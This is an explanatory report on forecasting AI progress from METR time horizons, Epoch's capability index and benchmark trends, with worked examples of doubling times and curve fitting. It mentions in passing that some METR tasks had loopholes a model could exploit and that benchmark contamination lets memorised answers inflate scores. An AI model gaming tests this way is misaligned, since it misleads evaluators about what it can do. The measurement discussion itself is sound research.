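# Projecting near-term AI deployment and autonomy from recent capability trends

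## What is being projected, and the terms used

Forecasters project near-term AI progress by working out how fast measured AI capabilities rose over the past few years and using that rate to estimate what systems will be able to do one or two years later. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models and publishes a chart of their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, that METR estimates the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Between late 2022 and the end of 2025, the longest time horizon rose from minutes at most to several hours.

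The projections concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In late 2026 the newest is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The set of frontier models changes every few months, so a trend in them follows whichever model leads at the time rather than a single product.

### Capability, autonomy and deployment

Forecasts of AI progress often merge three quantities that can change independently. Capability is what a system can do under test conditions. Autonomy is how much work a system completes in actual use without human help or correction. Deployment is how widely people use a system and for what work, and researchers measure it by the number of users, firms or tasks, or by spending.

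Some of the strongest models of 2026 were highly capable but had little deployment or autonomy. Between July and October, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, finished training three models that it had not released by early November. Rodriguez says they are better than any the public has seen in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's 11-week investigation inside the company. Yet human researchers stayed in control of the work and used the models largely as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. The models were hardly deployed outside the company. Outsiders also can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according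 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

ChatGPT in 2023 was the opposite. Huge numbers of people used it, but a person read nearly every answer before it had any effect.

Autonomy depends partly on what developers and users choose, so it doesn't automatically follow gains in capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. It shows how five designs could handle the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the same model capability but a different role for the user in each. The organisation using a system also helps decide how autonomous it is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that firms rate what an agent is technically able to do on one scale and decide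 how much they allow it to do on another, so a bank could permit a very capable system only to draft.

Anthropic has measured some of this in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. From August to December 2025, the tool's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice and called the difference a "deployment overhang". In this report's terms, it is a gap between capability and autonomy, because the users had already adopted the tool.

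The units are also easy to confuse. METR had credited a Claude model with tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand (a turn being a stretch of uninterrupted work by the model) ran longer than roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic warned against comparing the two figures directly, in a passage that Ftrain reposted, because the five hours describe how hard the task is for a human and the 42 minutes describe how long the model ran. METR makes the same point on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

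A model can also do well on a test but be too unreliable for useful autonomy. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that a model that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labour.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of the fastest forecasts, compares time horizons inferred from general benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates that the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Both sides of the comparison rest on estimates, and he adjusted OpenAI's figures to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Even so, the gap is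 large enough that forecasters need a separate step to get from capability to autonomy.

### From chat models to agents

AI systems changed in kind while forecasters were measuring them. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a chat model. A person typed a question, the model wrote an answer, and it did nothing more until the person sent another message.

The underlying system was a language model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. During training, a computer gives the model some text, compares its prediction with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of pieces of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. By a common rule of thumb, it is about six times the number of parameters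 multiplied by the number of pieces of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers have improved models largely by increasing training compute and by finding methods that get more out of each operation.

Reinforcement learning is another way to adjust the parameters. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training program changes the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For ChatGPT, OpenAI based the grades on human raters' comparisons of answers. In late 2024 it released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. o1 could try an approach, find a mistake and start again within one reply, and it did much better than chat models in mathematics and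 programming.

Agents became ordinary products in 2025. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each step. A program called the scaffold passes the goal to the model, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running some code. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or text. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way, and METR uses such scaffolds in its tests.

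According to Rodriguez, Claude could not look at a photo or search the internet in late 2023. By late 2025, Anthropic was claiming that it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a workplace chat application in that time. A developer's account of a showcase project is weak evidence of the model's typical performance, but nobody could have made that claim about a chat model.

How developers trained these systems matters for any projection. Reinforcement learning depends on grading a model's output, and a computer can grade a program or a mathematical answer in seconds. The choice of a research direction is much harder for a computer to grade, because success is ill-defined or takes months to show. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review on this difference. *AI R&D-relevant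 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, describes a task in which models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Automatic grading also makes it practical to run a test thousands of times. Forecasters therefore project from results that come mostly from the kind of work where the training method is strongest, and capability may grow more slowly in other work.

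### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length. Its doubling time is the time it takes to become twice as large. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months.

A quantity that doubles every 4 months doubles three times a year, so it grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. With a doubling time of 7 months, it grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two. These rates are close to the ones in dispute. METR's first estimate for time horizons was a doubling about every seven months, and for newer models the figure was three to four months, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in April 2026. A forecaster who starts from one-hour tasks would project 64-hour tasks (more than a week and a half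 of full-time work) after two years at the faster rate, or about 11-hour tasks at the slower one.

An ordinary chart shows such growth badly. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-2 (2019) at tasks that take a programmer two seconds and GPT-5 (August 2025) at tasks that take around three hours, about 5,400 times as long. On a chart 10 centimetres tall with GPT-5 at the top, GPT-2 would sit about a fiftieth of a millimetre above the bottom. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* puts GPT-4 at about five minutes, which would be less than 3 millimetres up.

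A logarithmic chart gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 10 minutes is as tall as the step from 1 hour to 10 hours. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. But large errors look small. If the highest value on a chart is 5,400 times the lowest, the chart spans a little over 12 doublings, and a model plotted at twice its true horizon appears only about a twelfth of the chart's height too high.

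A doubling time can also be used to convert a gap in autonomy into a delay. A 33-fold gap, like the one Naam found at OpenAI, is about five doublings. If autonomy in real work doubled every 4 months, it would reach today's test level in about 20 months. Naam argues that horizons in real work are growing more slowly than the test trend, so the gap is widening. For a long projection, it matters more whether he is right about the growth rate than about the current size of the gap.

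### Extending a line and modelling its causes

Forecasters can get from past measurements to a future value in two ways. Extending a trend line means fitting a line to the measurements and continuing it. This assumes that whatever produced the past rate will keep producing it, but doesn't require knowing what that was. Modelling the causes means naming the inputs to progress (training compute, research staff, better methods, help from AI itself), writing equations for how they combine, and forecasting each input. METR's progress report for February 2026 mentions a METR researcher's model of this kind, which forecasts the time until AI does nearly all the work of AI research and development.

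Anthropic's recent speed-up shows why the choice between extending a trend line and modelling its causes matters. Benchmark scores of its models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to METR findings quoted by The Indian Express. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason and judged that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If METR is right, better models should keep shortening the time to the next ones, and a straight line may be too cautious. If the economists are right, the pace depends on budgets, which can stop growing. The measured trend is the same under both explanations. A causal model can represent the difference,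 but it needs numbers that nobody outside the companies can check and that Anthropic has partly withheld.

Forecasters rely on trend lines partly because the record is short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) become too easy within years or even months. Few series therefore run long enough to reveal what drives them. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had covered before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Fourteen points are enough to fit a line, which has two unknowns, but a model with ten unknowns would fit almost any set of 14 points.

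Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing text falls as training compute rises, but no accepted theory predicts which tasks the model will then be able to do. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of time horizons, observes that there is no deep science of intelligence yet and that people fall back on loose words such as "spikiness" for systems that outdo experts at some things and fail at simple ones. The lack of a theory is a reason to use the trend, but an equally good reason to doubt that anyone would foresee its end.

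Moore's law is a respectable precedent for projecting from a trend. In the 1960s, Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling about every year and projected that this would continue. The growth lasted more than 50 years, although Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975. Even a lasting trend can change slope within a decade, and for AI a change in slope makes a large difference after two years.

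The remaining reason is that people have to make some decisions before they know more, and those decisions rely on a forecast even if nobody writes it down. Anthropic has committed to specific protections against theft of its models, and to closer monitoring of its own development work, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, so it has to guess when that will be. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how requirements for independent audits of AI are taking shape in state laws, White House agreements and Congress while concrete evidence remains scarce. The New York Times article reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that METR's curve keeps rising, and that some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one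 day replace whole departments.

To make a full projection, a forecaster first chooses a measure of capability that covers both weak past models and stronger future ones, and estimates its value for each model, with a margin of error. The forecaster then fits a trend, deciding how many years of data to use and whether the doubling time is constant. The next step is to extend the trend to the target date, give a range, and consider whether the causes of past growth, such as rising training compute, can last that long. From the projected test results, the forecaster estimates what work systems will complete without help, and from that, how many people and firms will use them and for what. Finally, the forecaster compares the result with other people's forecasts and runs a back-test, which means making the same projection from data available at an earlier date and comparing it with what followed.

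## Choosing a measure: what improved from late 2022 to the end of 2025

To draw one trend line from the first ChatGPT to the agents of December 2025, a forecaster needs a measure that gives meaningful values for both. Developers mostly announced new models with scores on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many of those scores into an index, and METR converts its test results into time horizons. All these measures rose steeply, but they differ in how much of the period they cover and how far forecasters can extend them beyond it.

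### Single benchmarks

For years the standard test of a language model was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. When it appeared in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, as Timothy B. Lee recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but scores rose less than four points over the next two years, to 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Developers then stopped reporting their MMLU scores. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for it to distinguish between them. Since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be random noise.

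SWE-bench covers more of the period. It consists of 2,294 problems that people had reported in open-source Python projects. Each model received the report and some of the project's code, and its fix had to pass the project's own tests. In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of the problems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, but on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in August 2024 after programmers had removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Claude 2 also had to write its fix in one reply, while the later models worked as agents that could open files and run code. Models clearly improved a great deal at fixing software, but the two scores shouldn't be plotted as a single trend.

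Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out in early 2025 as a harder successor to MMLU, whose lead author helped create it. OpenAI's o3-mini led at first with 13.4%, and by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%, according to Lee. Nobody could have projected an HLE score in 2023, because the exam didn't exist. Second Thoughts argues that this problem is general, and that forecasters can't predict the benchmark scores of the AIs of 2027 because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

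A benchmark can also be too hard to show progress. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, is a set of visual puzzles. In each one, the solver works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second in a few pairs of coloured grids, then applies it to a new grid. That spring, Second Thoughts observed that current models could solve almost none of these puzzles, although a person could often solve one in a few minutes. A forecaster extending those results would have predicted that scores would stay near zero. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was solving about 54% of the puzzles.

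Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the best score on a benchmark tends to follow an S-curve over time. It hardly moves while nearly every task is too hard, then climbs quickly, and slows when few unsolved tasks remain. A straight line fits only the middle of the curve. The best MMLU score rose 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or about 17 points a year between September 2020 and March 2023. At that rate, it would have passed 100% around the start of 2024.

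Plotting the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) removes the upper limit, but near the top of a benchmark the measured rate of progress then depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes about flawed questions. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, the odds on MMLU rose from 6.4 to 9.2, a factor of 1.4. But about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that knew everything would still score only about 93.5%. GPT-4 scored 7.1 points below that ceiling and GPT-4.1 scored 3.3 points below it. If only those points count as wrong answers, the same scores give odds that rose from about 12 to about 27, a factor of 2.2.

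Training on test problems, by contrast, inflates scores. Developers gather training text from the public internet, where benchmark questions and their answers also circulate. A model that has memorised the answers scores higher without being more capable. It would even reproduce errors in the official answers, so an MMLU score far above 93% would be suspicious. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because anyone can read the original programmers' fixes online.

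For a narrow question over a short period, a single benchmark may still be the best choice. For example, a bug-fixing benchmark suits a forecast of whether models will fix most well-described bugs by next year. But the benchmark must have been in use well before the forecast, and scores must still have room to rise at the target date. Few benchmarks last that long.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

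Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around the short life of benchmarks by combining many of them into one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets one number, its ability *A*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and the formula for the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 120 should score 12%. Successive ten-point increases in ability raise the expected score to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Ability has no maximum, so it can keep rising in a straight line while the score levels off near 100%.

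A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which links the old model's score to the new one's. This works only if enough models have scores away from 0% and 100% on both benchmarks. Because the program estimates everything together, new results can slightly change the values of old models.

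By this measure, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 154.7 in December 2025, an average of about 10.5 points a year. Epoch found that it grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

That acceleration may not extend to all capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, hadn't accelerated in the same way in a setup without external tools. Epoch warned that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

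Epoch sets the ECI scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It has to do this because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 154.7 isn't 23% more capable than one at 125.8. On any one benchmark, though, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, which is about 1.1 on the invented benchmark above.

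Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that this isn't enough. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, one needs a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. No measure of AI has that property. A higher score is evidence that a model is better, but a small gain in score could mean a large gain in what the model is good for, or the reverse. This is a serious problem for claims about acceleration, because stretching the upper part of a scale can make steady growth look like it is speeding up. Epoch's 90% figure describes growth in points and would differ on another equally defensible scale. The objection matters less to a forecaster who only needs to know when models will be able to do a particular task, provided scores can be used to predict that.

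A single score per model also hides uneven skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has an ECI of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lead comes partly from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* computes the index from software benchmarks alone and puts Fable 5.1 ahead, 167 to 164, so a forecaster interested in automated programming would rank Fable 5.1 above Astra.

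The index has kept rising at a similar pace in 2026. Epoch puts the growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (ixbt.com, 2026). The two rates cover different periods, so little can be inferred from the gap between them.

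METR found the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that this index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons use a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. All values below come from TH1.1, the edition METR published in January 2026.

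| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

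The horizon grew about 91-fold in 32 months, with most of the growth in the second half of that time. In a separate run on the same tasks, METR measured a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That is hardly distinguishable from GPT-4's horizon, given the intervals. The first reasoning model, o1, reached about 40 minutes at the end of 2024. Horizons and ECI both show progress speeding up at some point in 2024, but both rely heavily on programming and similar work, so they could both miss the same things about other kinds of work.

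The differences between neighbouring values in the table are uncertain. The intervals for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 overlap, so the apparent dip in May 2025 is weak evidence of a real decline. But even the lower end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval is about 25 times the upper end of the first GPT-4's.

Comparing figures from different editions can overstate or understate growth. METR's earlier edition gave the first GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes rather than 3.5. Comparing that earlier figure with the newer 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 59-fold growth instead of 91-fold. GPT-5's estimate changed even more, from 138 minutes to 214, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its current chart doesn't match the table exactly.

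Lewis's objection also applies to minutes and hours, because a tenfold increase does not always mean the same thing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. Outside the range of about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose with task length roughly as METR had assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

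Most of the jump from GPT-4o to o1 falls inside this easy stretch, so the chart probably overstates how much models improved in 2024. The growth during 2025, from one hour to more than five, falls outside it. In this respect, the 2025 data are a more reliable basis for projecting from the end of that year.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the 28.9 points that the frontier gained between March 2023 and December 2025 amount to almost six doublings. METR's 50% horizons doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. These results agree closely enough to use one series as a rough check on the other.

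In 2026 METR's estimates rose to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and by November to about a work week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. The work-week figure is less certain than the values in the table because *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports it second-hand from The Information. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to reach a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. His method assumes that the relation between index points and hours still holds well above the range where METR had measured it reliably.

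### Tests for a usable measure

Headroom matters most for a two-year projection. At the growth rates in dispute, horizons would become 11 to 64 times as long in that time, and a benchmark on which models already score 80% could not measure that change. METR also ran out of sufficiently long tasks. The hardest in TH1.1 take a person about 30 hours, and once a model solved some of these, the suite had little left that could show its limit. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. In May 2026 METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it did not publish results from a suite with much longer tasks until November. ECI did better during those months because Epoch can add a harder benchmark whenever one appears, and it could still separate Astra, Fable 5.1 and Sol by a few points.

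A measure also needs comparable conditions over several years, which are hard to maintain even when the tasks stay the same. When METR moved its tests to different software, its time horizon estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of the change was within the margin of error, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 really had performed better under the old software, which gave the models slightly different instructions and tools. An error of a third would badly mislead someone comparing two models released a month apart, but it makes little difference over a period in which horizons grew 91-fold.

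People outside the field should be able to understand the unit. Horizons have a clear advantage here, since a manager can picture a five-hour task but not 154.7 points. However, METR's times describe a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code well may need as little as a tenth of the time, according to an estimate that Naam cites, so a five-hour horizon could correspond to half an hour of that person's work.

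By these three tests, time horizons are the best main series for a projection from the end of 2025. ECI is the best check on them, and becomes more useful where METR lacks suitable tasks.

The remaining test is how closely the measure resembles the work being forecast, and both measures do poorly on it. METR rated its longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", meaning the ways real work is less tidy than a test. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to figures that Second Thoughts quotes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its November suite includes some work that requires judgment, such as grading philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people on that work.

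A high ECI does not guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily business. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Records of actual work come closest to what a forecaster wants to know. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But like a benchmark score, a success rate has a ceiling of 100%. The tasks also change from month to month, because researchers hand over different work as the agents improve, so the rate could rise partly because the tasks got easier, or stay flat despite real gains. And the monthly data begin only in January 2026, too late for anyone projecting from the end of 2025.

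## Measuring how long a task a model can complete

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR published the method for estimating time horizons in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents seemed to have the knowledge and skill for single steps but struggled to string many together. If so, task length should help predict whether an agent will succeed. On METR's tasks, the time that human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR also warned that the same models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the real-world impact of the growth in time horizons was unclear.

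METR measures a model's horizon in hours indirectly, calculating it from a set of tasks, the times people took to do them, the model's passes and failures, and a fitted curve. Changing any of these can move the estimate by tens of percent, and by much more for the strongest models.

### Tasks and human times

METR's tasks come from three collections: RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of short tasks called SWAA. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with instructions such as "implement this function" or "train this classifier". A program scores each result automatically. Each task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A true multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault.

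METR hires professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who pass, which one slow person affects less than the ordinary average. If four people pass in 30, 40, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is about 54 minutes and the ordinary average is 62.5.

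Nguyen and Fithian, the statisticians who re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems, report that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 and used an expert's figure instead. One reason was that too few people had passed some tasks.

### Running the model

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold for it and fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six independent times on every task in the test set, with limits on time and the amount of text the model may process. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because the test software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious results.

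Six runs at one task provide much less information than single runs at six different tasks, because runs at the same task tend to end the same way. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the models, every run had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent draws from the fitted curve. So a success rate of 50% at some length mostly reflects a split between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. METR therefore needs more tasks rather than more runs to narrow the margin of error.

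### Fitting the curve

METR describes each model by two numbers, its 50% horizon *h* and a slope *b*. The probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

When the task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%. Each time the task length halves, the odds of success rise by a factor of e^*b*, which is about 2.7 if *b* is 1. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with log₂ *h* as the model's ability and log₂ *t* as the task's difficulty. But Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long the task takes people.

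Suppose a model attempts each of four tasks six times. A computer then adjusts *h* and *b* until the curve fits the results as closely as possible.

| Human time (minutes) | Successful runs out of 6 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 97% |
| 16 | 4 | 76% |
| 64 | 2 | 24% |
| 256 | 0 | 3% |

The best fit in this invented example has a slope of about 1.15 and a horizon of 32 minutes, although none of the four tasks takes 32 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes.

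The real calculation doesn't count all tasks equally. METR sorts them into 79 families of similar tasks, because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. It then weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

METR's curve does not follow from any theory of how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two curves to AI models' results on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. One was METR's, and the other assumed that the chance of success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. In the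 example above, exponential decay with a 32-minute horizon would give success rates of 92%, 71%, 25% and 0.4%, which are close to METR's curve except on the longest task. The choice of curve therefore matters little where a model passes some tasks and fails others, but it matters far more when a forecaster uses the curve for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon.

### The margin of error

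METR's intervals show how far an estimate might move if METR had used a different set of similar tasks. METR draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs at each task, then fits a new curve and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's published runs, used 1,000 resamples of task families, so its intervals leave out the 25 lowest and 25 highest results.

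This procedure treats each human time as exact, although it may come from only a few people or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added that uncertainty to the calculation, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. That change is small because the upper end of an interval is often already at least twice the estimate.

### The change from TH1 to TH1.1

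METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 to make TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit.

The added long tasks narrowed the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But long tasks matter most for the strongest models, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 (16%), compared with 6 of the 14 in TH1 (43%). It estimated the rest.

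The revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR changed its test software at the same time, but the new tasks account for most of the difference. For example, on the old tasks, the new software lowered the horizon of OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78. On the new tasks, METR measured 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

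The older models' estimates fell and the newer models' rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A change of that size would be within the margin of error if the tasks were entirely new, but TH1.1 kept much of TH1. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. A forecaster who uses the 131-day figure is therefore relying partly on which tasks METR had ready in January 2026.

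### The ceiling

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The suite has plenty of these for weaker models. As models improve, the 50% length exceeds that of most tasks in the suite, and the estimate comes to depend on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

Suppose a model completes 70% of its runs at 16-hour tasks and the slope of its curve is 0.5. The formula gives a horizon of about 52 hours. The horizon would be 28 hours at a success rate of 60% and 109 hours at 80%. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so ten percentage points correspond to about three tasks. A few lucky passes or one badly written scoring program could double the estimate.

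The horizon also depends on the slope. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.5, a 70% success rate at 16 hours would give a horizon of 29 hours rather than 52. METR originally fitted a separate slope for each model. In work for METR, Alexander Barry tried a single slope for all models, so that results from weaker models, which fail more often, help estimate the slope for stronger ones. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well each method predicted results that hadn't been used for fitting, and Barry's version did better on 11 of 12 measures.

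The ceiling makes the upper end of an interval especially uncertain, as with Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is still informative because it is based on many tasks of a few hours, most of which the model completed. The upper end is so high mainly because the suite had no tasks hard enough to rule out 66 hours.

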